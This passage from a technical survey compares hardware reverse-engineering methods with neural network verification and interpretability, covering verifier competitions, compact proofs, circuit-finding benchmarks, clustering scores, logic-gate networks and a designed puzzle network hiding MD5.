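In practice, verifiers avoid most of the cases by calculating bounds. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. The difference between f and g is ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x, and bounding each term separately shows only that it lies between −2 and 2. If the verifier splits the range at 0, the first term is 0 for positive x and the other two cancel. For negative x, the second term is 0 and the remaining two cancel. Choosing good splits saves a lot of time. Davis (2026) reports consistent speedups in two verifiers from a strategy that looks ahead before choosing a split.

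### What verifiers can handle now

The newest report listed by VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, covers 2025. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), seven programs compete on 25 sets of problems. Many of the problems ask whether any small change to an input can push the output outside given limits. These are some results for the winner, a program called α,β-CROWN:

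| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Logical formulas encoded as ReLU networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

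In the competition, verifiers did better on the largest network, VGG-16, than on two- and three-layer transformers about 2,000 times smaller, but the comparison isn't fair. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, while the developers of the transformer problems removed the easy ones beforehand. Transformers are also harder to verify because attention involves more complicated functions than ReLU.

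Neural network verifiers are less trustworthy than SAT solvers. The developers of one test set built its 50 properties to be false, with counterexamples that are hard to find. Two verifiers reported proofs, one for 12 of the properties and the other for 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. They describe requiring checkable proofs from every verifier as a longer-term goal.

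### Proofs that rely on an explanation

Most verifiers do not use what researchers know about how a network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such knowledge to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

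There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so Gross and colleagues could simply run a model on all of them. Their first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 17, 8, 52, 30, they can check simpler inputs that contain the largest number (52), the last number (30) and copies of just one of the others. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The table shows the average accuracy that each proof guarantees:

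| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the model | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on the errors | 4 million | almost 0% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Ten unexplained errors of up to 0.1 each might typically add up to about 0.3, but the worst case is 1, so the proof must use that figure. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unstructured errors as a key obstacle. When they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger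 than the actual error.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, with the guarantee measuring accuracy and the length of the proof measuring simplicity. The hardware standard of Efe and colleagues also covers accuracy and simplicity, but they could require exact equivalence and then measure compression, whereas Gross and colleagues had to trade accuracy against simplicity.

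### Finding network circuits with guarantees

A more modest goal is to prove that a network circuit behaves like the whole network near particular inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join the network and the circuit at their inputs, much like a miter, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other. Their program starts with the whole network, tries removing one part at a time, and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

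They compared this with the usual approach, which tests each removal on sampled inputs. The parts are neurons for MNIST and groups of neurons that share weights for the rest:

| Images | Parts kept, sampling | Sampled circuits that held up | Parts kept, proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
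| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed to match the network somewhere in the small region around the test inputs. Keeping at most a few more parts would have prevented this. The proved circuits match the network everywhere in that region, but the proof does not cover images further away.

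Finding the smallest circuit is harder than checking one. The goal is to determine whether there is a small circuit that works for all inputs, which is the same "exists, for all" pattern as in component matching. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of this search are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is enough. They also identified a weaker goal that is easy to reach, which is to find a circuit with at least one part it can't work without. Suppose a network has a thousand parts, listed in any order. The network works with all its parts and fails once they are all removed, so if we remove them in order, at some point removing one more part causes a failure. A binary search finds such a point in about ten tests.

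### Removing parts and measuring the change

Proofs are rare in interpretability research. Researchers usually use ablation instead. They remove a part of the network, or replace its activation with another value, and measure how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on another input. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that uses the worst possible replacement.

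An ordinary ablation tests only a few replacement values for a removed part, and the choice of values can affect the result. The part may never be zero in the intact network, for example, so setting it to zero may be misleading. Hadad and colleagues found circuits by setting the removed parts to zero or to their averages, then checked whether each circuit still worked when those parts took any values they could have over a small range of inputs. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits still worked, depending on the images and the replacement.

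Removing parts one at a time can also make useless parts look essential. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which the correct output is x₂:

```
v1 = x₂        v2 = x₁        v3 = x₁
output = v1 XOR v2 XOR v3 = x₂
```

Of the three parts, v1 alone gives the correct output, because v2 and v3 only cancel each other out. Removing any one part makes the output wrong, so removing them one at a time makes all three seem necessary. Testing every combination would show that v2 and v3 can be removed together, but 30 parts already have about a billion combinations.

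Rare inputs are the most serious gap for safety. An equivalence check against the clean design would return a hardware Trojan's trigger as a counterexample. But if part of a neural network mattered only after a particular phrase, an ablation study that never used the phrase would make that part look unimportant.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can also arrive at several network circuits for one behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. Ablation still provides useful evidence, and it works on models far beyond what any verifier can handle. A failed ablation test can refute an explanation, just as a counterexample refutes equivalence.

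### Size, continuous values or a missing specification

Continuous values are probably the least important of these obstacles. ReLU networks divide into linear cases, and a network running on a digital chip is a finite circuit, since each number has a fixed number of bits. Exact equality is usually the wrong standard, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Allowing a tolerance avoids this problem but makes merging inexact. SAT sweeping adds no error when it merges two equivalent wires, but a verifier that merged two activations that agreed to within 0.01 would have to carry that error through every later layer, and the errors could build up as they did for Gross and colleagues.

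Size is a much bigger obstacle. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters. If each one required a multiplier as large as C6288, a circuit that processes one token would need roughly 300 billion gates. Even with smaller multipliers, the circuit would consist largely of the kind of arithmetic that is hardest for SAT solvers.

A reverse engineer doesn't need the original RTL to check a rewrite, because the netlist itself is the specification. A neural network can play the same role, as it does for Hadad and colleagues, but researchers usually lack a description precise enough to compare with it. "The model combines Dallas with the idea of a capital" doesn't specify an output for every prompt, so we can't build a miter to compare it with the network.

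A more precise explanation could also make the proof easier. If it specified the expected values of certain activations at several points in the network, a verifier could check one section of the network at a time, as SAT sweeping does. The explanation would also have to specify how much error each section may add, and for which inputs. Gross and colleagues came close to this for a model that finds the largest of four numbers, but even for that model, the shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees.

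## Scoring recovered modules against a known answer

Hardware researchers test their methods on designs whose original description they have. Both the scoring and the test designs affect how good a method looks. Interpretability researchers rarely have such a description of a network, so some build networks that implement a program they already know.

### Coverage, purity and normalized mutual information

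Meade and colleagues criticize coverage because it doesn't measure whether a tool's labels are right. A tool that labelled all 14 gates of the 4-bit adder "multiplier" would have 100% coverage. Counting the complete words a tool finds can also mislead. If the tool merges two words into one group, the group contains every bit of both, so a researcher could count both as found even though the tool missed the boundary between them.

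Normalized mutual information (NMI) avoids this by comparing the whole recovered grouping P with the true grouping T. It uses entropy, H, which measures how uncertain we are about which group a randomly chosen bit belongs to. The mutual information, I, is how much of the uncertainty about a bit's true word disappears once we know its recovered group:

```
H   = −Σ s · log₂(s)      where s is each group's share of the bits
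NMI = 2 · I(T, P) / (H(T) + H(P))
```

Suppose eight flip-flops hold two 4-bit words, and a tool recovers one word correctly but splits the other in half:

```
H(T) = 1
H(P) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5
I    = 1        (the recovered group always reveals the true word)
NMI  = 2·1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.8
```

If the tool merges all eight bits, the recovered group reveals nothing about the true word, so I and the NMI are both 0. Albartus and colleagues also report purity, which is the share of bits that belong to the most common true word in their recovered group. The two scores react differently to different mistakes:

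| Recovered groups | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Both words correct | 1 | 1 |
| One word split in half | 0.80 | 1 |
| One bit placed in the wrong word | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Every bit in a group of its own | 0.50 | 1 |
| All eight bits merged | 0 | 0.50 |

The fourth row is a weakness of NMI. A tool that groups nothing at all gets half marks, and on a large netlist it gets more. Meade and colleagues list the entropy of the true grouping for each of their four test circuits, which is enough to calculate what this empty answer would score. (The calculation takes their entropies to be in natural logarithms, which is the only reading that fits the register sizes of the two processors.) Here it is beside the average scores of two methods they tested, REBUS and grouping by shared control signals:

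| Netlist | Every flip-flop alone | REBUS | Control signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| MSP430 processor | 0.79 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.59 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 0.83 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.47 |
| RSA encryption | 0.62 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.90 |

REBUS had the best averages on the first three circuits, but grouping nothing would have scored about the same. Its scores are therefore no evidence that it succeeded, though it may have, since different groupings can have the same NMI. The control-signal method's 0.90 on the RSA circuit is much more convincing.

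DANA scored 0.90 on the chip version of OpenTitan. If all of OpenTitan's registers were 32 bits wide, the empty answer, which leaves every bit in its own group, would score about 0.79. DANA's result is therefore good, but less impressive than 0.90 would be on a scale that starts at 0. Purity doesn't help here, since the empty answer has perfect purity. Adjusted mutual information corrects the problem by subtracting what a random grouping with the same group sizes would score, so the empty answer gets 0.

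### More than one right answer

NMI in its usual form also requires every flip-flop to belong to exactly one true word. When synthesis keeps a single copy of a bit that two words share, whoever prepares the answer key has to assign the bit to one of them, and a tool that assigns it to the other gets a lower score. Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Kertész published a version of NMI for overlapping groups in 2009, but Meade and colleagues used the usual form.

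The answer key can also depend on how an engineer wrote the code. Code that declares one 8-bit register and code that declares two 4-bit registers can produce identical netlists. A tool that recovers two 4-bit groups would score 1 if the code declared two registers and 0 if it declared one.

In a similar case, Albartus and colleagues expected OpenTitan's hashing unit to have a 512-bit message register, but DANA found sixteen 32-bit registers. The chip's documentation also describes sixteen registers, so DANA was right. If the engineers had declared a single register, the same result would have counted as sixteen fragments. Albartus and colleagues conclude that high NMI and purity together reliably indicate a good recovery, but that moderately low scores are weak evidence of either a good or a bad one. It would be fairer to prepare several defensible answer keys for each netlist and give a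 tool its best score among them.

### Repeating published results

A score is more useful if other researchers can reproduce it. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce results from across the field. Of the 187 papers in their survey, 31 offered code, data or other materials, in 30 packages because two papers shared one. Five packages were no longer accessible and one was only partly accessible. All 20 available tools ran, but only six ran without problems. Two research assistants spent at least six hours on each package, and often much longer, without contacting its creators.

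Eighteen papers had everything needed for a test, and the assistants reproduced the key results of seven, which is 4% of all the papers but 39% of those they could test. Most of the gap comes from researchers who published nothing to check. Researchers shared materials for only 7% of papers with industry affiliations and 10% of those with defence funding or affiliations, compared with 19% of the rest.

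DANA and GNN-RE were among the failures, although Xu and Pagliarini got similar scores when they ran DANA on its nine test designs with a different gate library.

### A real chip and a known design

The iPhone 7 study by Klix and colleagues is the fullest public test of these methods on a commercial device. It is one of the seven reproduced papers, but Klix also co-wrote the survey, so that reproduction wasn't fully independent.

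The team first simplified the netlist by removing buffers and duplicate gates and breaking complicated lookup tables into multiplexers and simple gates, which left 5,496 gates. They then looked for words and modules. They used chains of carry elements to find candidate arithmetic modules, and a solver to check whether each one added or counted. They used DANA to group the flip-flops, keeping the registers they had already identified fixed. A program passed the known bit order of adders and memories along the wires to neighboring registers and multiplexers.

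| Structure | Gates | How found |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 1,342 | Automatically |
| Multiplexers | 1,217 | Automatically |
| Arithmetic | 692 | Automatically |
| Other datapath modules | 688 | By hand |
| Control logic | 631 | By hand |

Together these make up 4,570 gates, or 83% of the simplified netlist, and the team found 29% of them by hand. The 83% measures how much of the netlist has been labeled. Apple's design is secret, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the labels are correct.

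To find out what the chip computes, the team simulated it with signals recorded through a small circuit board between the chip and the phone. Nearly all the calculations took place in four units that multiply numbers and add up the products. The team traced where each unit's inputs came from at each step, used this to write equations for the calculations, and turned the equations into a Python program whose outputs matched the recordings.

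The team gave the program to a signal-processing expert, who didn't need to know anything about the netlist. The expert recognised filters, a stage that estimates the position and speed of the phone's vibration motor, and a controller that corrects the motor's movement. The whole analysis took months, partly because the team had to build many of its own tools.

The match covers only what the phone did while the team was recording. In this respect, the study is more like interpretability research on a large model than a laboratory test on a known netlist.

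Klix and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with more automated versions of their tools on a Hilbert transformer, a signal-processing design whose source code they had. DANA grouped the registers with an NMI of 1.00, and every recovered bit order was correct. Another program traced the calculations automatically. An expert who didn't know what the design was took a few days to identify it and draw a block diagram that largely matched the official one.

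The known design is similar to Apple's, so the result makes the iPhone recovery more credible, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of chip. On six open-source designs, each synthesized for two FPGA families, the tools recovered an average of 86% of the bit orders, and 97% of those were right. The solver confirmed the function of 94% of the carry chains. But confirmed arithmetic made up from 1% to 91% of the gates outside the flip-flops, and the tools did worse on processors than on signal-processing designs.

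### Transformers compiled from a known program

For neural networks, the closest equivalent of a netlist with known source code is a transformer compiled by Tracr. As Lindner, Kramár and colleagues explain in *Tracr* (2023), the programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. This one calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
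is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line works on each token separately, so Tracr turns it into an MLP layer. The second marks which positions each token may look at, and the third takes an average over those positions. Together they become an attention head. For the input "x a c x", the variables have these values:

```
is_x:   1    0    0    1
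frac:   1   1/2  1/3  1/2
```

Tracr works out every value a variable can take, builds each operation from a library of ready-made parts, and assigns the parts to layers. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. In this example the stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 describe the input and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac`.

The compiled model has four layers, alternating between attention and MLP, but the program needs only the second and third. A method for finding network circuits should pick out those two. A common score is the probability that the method ranks a random part of the true circuit above a random part outside it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

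This test is far too easy. The two unused layers write nothing to the residual stream, so a program that only checked which layers had any output would get a perfect score. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not necessarily realistic. To make them more realistic, they compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions and trained the projection so that the model still computed the same thing. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition.

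TracrBench (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides more test cases, but they are no more realistic. It contains 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. Writing the programs took considerable human effort because GPT-4 Turbo, the best language model tested, produced correct code for only 57 of 101 programs. If only the original program counted as correct, some working answers would be scored as wrong, including many from Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler.

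### Planting a circuit by training

*InterpBench* trains its networks to follow a known program instead of assembling the weights directly. The training relies on swapping values between two runs. Suppose one run reads "x a c x" and another reads "a a x a". If we copy `is_x` from the second run into the first, the program's output changes:

```
is_x (copied):   0    0    1    0
frac:            0    0   1/3  1/4
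```

Training adjusts the network until swapping the activations of the matching part has the same effect. It also swaps the activations of parts that should not belong to the circuit and penalizes any resulting change in the output.

The resulting weights look natural, but the network may differ from an ordinary one in the ways that matter most. Training has made everything outside the planted circuit irrelevant, while an ordinary network may have backup copies of a mechanism or use one neuron for several tasks. A method that does well on planted circuits could therefore fail on ordinary networks.

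The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), combines a planted circuit with models that researchers actually study. It has four tasks and five models, and only the model taken from InterpBench has a known circuit. For the others, which include an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, MIB measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves when everything outside it is replaced:

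```
faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)
```

Suppose the whole model scores the correct answer 4 points above the incorrect one. If this gap is 3 points for the circuit alone and 0 for a model with every part replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. MIB calculates faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and reports two scores. The first improves as faithfulness rises, and the second improves as faithfulness gets closer to 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 does well on the first but is penalised on the second, because it exaggerates the model's behaviour.

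Another part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. The best results came from a method that is given the variable's definition and searches for directions that behave like the variable when their values are swapped between inputs. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. This is some evidence against the view that researchers must extract features first, although it covers only the variables in MIB's tasks.

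A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the removed parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly minor changes in how researchers remove parts can greatly change the score. Researchers can therefore compare two circuits' scores only if they test both circuits in exactly the same way.

All these benchmarks test whether a method can locate a mechanism. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) criticizes Tracr, TracrBench and InterpBench for this focus on location, and introduces a benchmark for AI agents that have to explain what a circuit's parts do. It uses InterpBench's models, so the agents' explanations can be compared with the RASP program. Hardware researchers make the same distinction between locating and explaining when they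 separate partitioning from module identification.

### What the microprocessor experiment tested

Jonas and Kording also tested methods against a known answer in their study of the 6502 processor. They disabled transistors, sorted them by their connections, and tried several other standard methods from neuroscience.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel that the game had just drawn. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness, although they have no direct role in setting it. The paper also averaged activity over regions of the chip, much as an electrode does in a brain, and found rhythms like those neuroscientists report. A method that looks for a few underlying patterns in the activity of all the transistors did find real signals, including the clock and the signal that distinguishes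 reading from writing.

Most of these results would have looked publishable if they had come from a brain. Without engineers' understanding of the 6502, Jonas and Kording could not have told that the results missed how the chip fetches instructions, moves data between registers and does arithmetic.

One objection is that methods meant for noisy, highly parallel brain tissue may not suit a processor, which has a clock, very few kinds of part and a human designer. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but don't think they excuse the failure, because nothing in the methods would warn a user that they had stopped working. The objection is also weaker for artificial networks, which have more in common with a chip than brains do.

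A better reply is that a video game was a poor choice of experiment because it uses almost every part of a processor at once. If the researchers had repeated a single addition with different numbers, the transistors that changed would have helped locate the adder. Interpretability researchers usually run more controlled experiments like this, for example by replacing Dallas with Oakland in a prompt and leaving the rest unchanged.

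The experiment also doesn't show that a chip's netlist can't be understood from the bottom up. Subramanyan and colleagues recovered counters and an arithmetic unit from the 8051, a processor of similar complexity, with methods that exploit how engineers build such circuits. Jonas and Kording compared their results informally with the known design and gave no overall score, so we can't say how much worse they did than the hardware methods.

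### Toy designs and artificial models

Both fields have benchmarks that are easier than the real task. Albartus and colleagues complain that ISCAS-85, the most popular set of hardware test circuits, was over 30 years old, had no flip-flops and no circuit larger than about 3,500 gates, and was never meant for reverse engineering. Many newer tests leave out the optimizations and wiring errors found in real chips. In interpretability, the only models with known answers are small and artificial, and researchers have not agreed on answers for realistic ones.

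The hardware problem is easier to fix. Researchers can take a large open-source processor, synthesize it with aggressive optimization, deliberately add wiring errors, and still have the original code to score against. Karadağ and colleagues recommend this kind of test.

Interpretability researchers can't make a harder benchmark simply by compiling a bigger program, because scale isn't the main difference between a compiled model and a trained one. They would have to imitate the irregularities that training produces, and they don't know all of them. Planted circuits can still rule out bad methods, because a method that can't find a planted mechanism in a small network is unlikely to find an unknown one in a large network.

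## Binarized and logic-gate networks as trained netlists

Some neural networks consist almost entirely of bits and logic once training ends, so hardware tools can read them directly. Engineers build them to run fast on small chips rather than to be easy to understand. Their parts are exact, like those of the circuits a hardware analyst normally works with, but nobody designed them. A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street is the opposite case, a network of ordinary ReLU neurons that a person designed.

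### Neurons that count agreements

In a binarized network, the weights and the signals between neurons are all +1 or −1. A weight times an input gives +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ, so a neuron that adds up these products is counting agreements. It outputs +1 if the total reaches a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0, this neuron outputs +1:

```
weights:    +1   −1   +1
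inputs:     +1   −1   −1
products:   +1   +1   −1      total = +1 (two agreements, one difference)
```

A trained neuron usually also has a few constants that are not binary. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to remove them without approximation. The weighted sum of the neuron's inputs is always a whole number, so rounding a fractional threshold up doesn't change the output. In one example, a neuron has weights +1 and −1 and five other constants, which together make it output +1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least −1.27. The difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron is an OR gate with its second input inverted.

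A neuron with three inputs, equal weights and a threshold of 0 outputs +1 whenever at least two inputs are +1. In terms of bits, this majority function is ab + bc + ca, the same as the carry in an adder column. If one weight is −1, the neuron computes the borrow in a subtractor. A bitslice search like that of Subramanyan and colleagues would match both functions, even if the neurons' inputs were features of a photograph.

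An analyst could catch this mistake by looking for the rest of the adder. Each column also needs a sum bit, which is the XOR of the same three signals and can't be computed by a single neuron of this kind, and each column's carry has to feed into the next column.

Most binarized neurons have far more than three inputs. On a chip, a neuron that reads 784 pixels becomes a large bit-counting circuit, typically built from adders. Even if a component matcher labeled every adder correctly, the analyst still wouldn't know which pattern in the image makes the count high.

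### Exact answers for small networks

To give a counting neuron to a SAT solver, Narodytska and colleagues keep track of partial counts. The variable r[i, j] is 1 if at least j of the first i inputs agree with their weights:

```
r[i, j] = r[i−1, j]  OR  (agree[i] AND r[i−1, j−1])
```

A neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100 agreements needs about 20,000 of these variables. The network for handwritten digits had only 500 hidden neurons, but the formulas for the tests averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

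They also gave a formula for checking whether two networks are equivalent, which is in effect a miter. Their experiments tested only robustness, meaning whether a small change to an image can change the network's answer. When each pixel could change by one brightness level, the solver settled 180 of 200 digit images within five minutes each. On digits with photographic backgrounds and a limit of three levels, it settled 107, and a second method that searches the first block of layers separately from the rest settled 119.

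According to Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, most exact methods still handle only networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. Their own solver avoids the huge formulas by keeping each counting rule whole. Take a majority neuron with one inverted input:

```
x4 = 1  exactly when  x1 + (NOT x2) + x3 ≥ 2
```

Given that x4 is 0 and x1 is 1, the solver can immediately infer that x2 is 1 and x3 is 0. The solver also logs proofs, and a separate program confirmed them for 124 of 125 cases in which no harmful change exists, compared with 77 for the best conventional approach. Running the proof checker also exposed a bug in the solver.

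Large binarized networks remain hard to verify. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) tested nine networks that classify images of digits. They measured the largest total change to an image that they could prove harmless within an hour, meaning that it would not alter the classification. A total change of 1 can turn one pixel from black to white. Their best method averaged 7.23 on a network with 200 hidden neurons but only 3.88 on one with 1,100. The larger network was more accurate, with an error rate of 2.3% compared with 7.5%.

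None of these proofs identifies what any neuron detects, which is the question that interpretability researchers usually ask.

### Training the choice of gate

A trained logic-gate network has no weights. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, give each unit two inputs and use training to select which of the 16 possible two-input functions it computes. Training requires gradual adjustments, so while it runs, signals can take any value from 0 to 1 and a formula replaces each gate. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, as in the algebraic checks of multipliers. OR becomes a + b − ab. If a and b are the probabilities that two independent inputs are 1, each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1.

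During training, every unit is a mixture of all 16 functions:

```
output = p₀·f₀(a, b) + p₁·f₁(a, b) + ... + p₁₅·f₁₅(a, b)
```

Each unit's gate probabilities, the p's, add up to 1, and training adjusts them. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate. A unit that is 70% AND and 30% XOR would output 0.7 when both inputs are 1, but once it becomes a plain AND gate it outputs 1. Such differences could add up over many layers, but most units settle almost completely on one gate during training, and on MNIST the conversion to single gates changes accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The network has a group of output gates for each class and assigns an image to the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

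The early networks worked well only up to about six layers. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, reached 23 by starting most units as gates that simply pass on one input. They also applied small trees of gates at every position in the image, as convolutional networks do with weights. These are some results from both papers:

| Network | Images | Gates | Accuracy |
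|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, small | MNIST | 48,000 | 97.69% |
| 2022, large | MNIST | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| 2024, largest | MNIST | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
| 2022, small | CIFAR-10 | 48,000 | 51.27% |
| 2022, largest | CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| 2024, medium | CIFAR-10 | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| 2024, largest | CIFAR-10 | 61 million | 86.29% |

A binarized network with the same accuracy as the previous network needs about 1.78 billion gates, 29 times as many, because its neurons add up many inputs.

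Training is still slow and becomes harder with depth. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) traced these problems to the 16 adjustable numbers in each unit. Its replacement for these numbers makes the model four times smaller during training and reduces the number of training steps by a factor of 8.5.

### Wires chosen before training

In the 2022 design, the connections between gates are chosen at random before training and never change. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes the wiring as "randomly initialized and frozen". A tool that clustered gates only by their connections would therefore find the same clusters before and after training, so the clusters could not reflect anything the network had learned.

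The chosen gates affect which wires matter. Of the 16 two-input functions, the two constants ignore both inputs, and four others pass on or invert one input and ignore the other. Petersen and colleagues found many pass-through gates and inverters in the middle layers of a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. Synthesis removes the pass-through gates, so the remaining wiring depends partly on training. A researcher could test whether the remaining wiring forms meaningful clusters by shuffling the trained gates over the same wires, much as Filan and colleagues shuffled weights.

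The 2024 networks have more structure, which the researchers built in. The same tree of gates appears at every position in the image, so a search for repeated logic should find it easily. Petersen and colleagues also divided the channels into groups with no connections between them, to make the wires easier to lay out on a chip. A partitioning tool would probably find these groups and score them very highly, although the researchers didn't choose them for what they compute.

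Newer methods learn the wiring too. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026), a network of 512,000 gates with learned connections was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a randomly wired one with 1.28 million. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports that learning every connection initially made deeper networks less accurate, but changes to the training method kept accuracy stable up to ten layers. Networks with learned wiring would be a fairer test for partitioning. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead uses a fixed wiring pattern that gives every gate direct access to the original input. Those input wires could obscure clusters as a chip's reset lines do.

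### Hardware tools on trained gates

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to recover words or modules from a trained logic-gate network. In the closest work, *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the architecture "netlist-like" and check it with a SAT solver. They join two copies of one network, much like a miter, and give both the same personal data except for an attribute such as ethnicity. The solver then looks for a case where one copy makes a confident prediction and the other predicts a different class.

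The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. For almost every network, the solver found within eight hours the confidence level above which no such case exists. The exceptions were networks with more than 100 gates per layer trained on a credit dataset with 16 attributes, the most of any dataset in the study. The result shows whether the network treats two groups alike, but not which gates are responsible for any difference.

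Many recovery tools would find little in these networks. Without flip-flops, there are no registers for DANA to group and no state machines to extract, although *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) describes a version that processes sequences. An adder search would find the ordinary adders that Petersen and colleagues use to sum the output bits when they run the finished network, but people designed that part rather than training it.

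### A neural network that someone designed

Jane Street published a neural network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it did. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input, including the example "vegetable dog". According to the firm's account, a university student named Alex soon noticed that all the weights were whole numbers. Ordinary training would not produce such weights, so somebody must have constructed the network deliberately.

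The puzzle suggested starting with the last two layers. The second-to-last layer had 48 neurons in three sets of 16, and the last layer combined the sets with weights of 1, −2 and 1. For each of 16 bytes v, this compares v with a fixed number x stored in the neurons' constants:

```
ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

v = x − 1:    0 −  0 + 0  =  0
v = x:        0 −  0 + 1  =  1
v = x + 1:    0 −  2 + 2  =  0
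v = x + 5:    4 − 10 + 6  =  0
```

The result is 1 if v equals x and 0 for every other whole number. The last neuron adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its total is positive only when all 16 bytes match. A nearly correct input produces the same output as a random guess, so a search that improves the input in small steps can't tell whether it is getting closer.

Alex still had to work out how the earlier layers turned a text into 16 bytes. He traced connections for hours without finding a part he could understand. He then wrote the network as an integer program, with a binary variable for whether each ReLU was on, as neural network verifiers do, but the solver did not finish.

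Next, he simplified the network. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the nodes only copied a value, so he merged them with the nodes they copied. He also merged neurons with identical inputs and removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative number. Hardware analysts do much the same when they delete buffers and duplicate gates. These steps reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and showed that it contained only a few kinds of node.

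The solver still didn't finish. Alex calculated the range of values that each node could take and found that many could only be 0 or 1. He switched to a SAT solver, using 200,000 variables, one for each possible value of each node. After a day, the solver had reduced the problem to 20,000 variables, but it got no further.

Alex finally made progress by considering that a person had designed the puzzle to be solvable but had apparently included a function that no solver could reverse. Hash functions fit this description because they turn a text into a short fixed-length value that is easy to compute but very hard to work backwards from. The layer widths also followed a pattern that repeated exactly 32 times, and ChatGPT told him that common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. He ran several hash functions on test inputs, compared the results with the network's second-to-last layer,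 and found that MD5 matched.

The solver got stuck because the network outputs 1 only if its input produces a particular MD5 value, and finding such an input is hard however tidy the netlist is.

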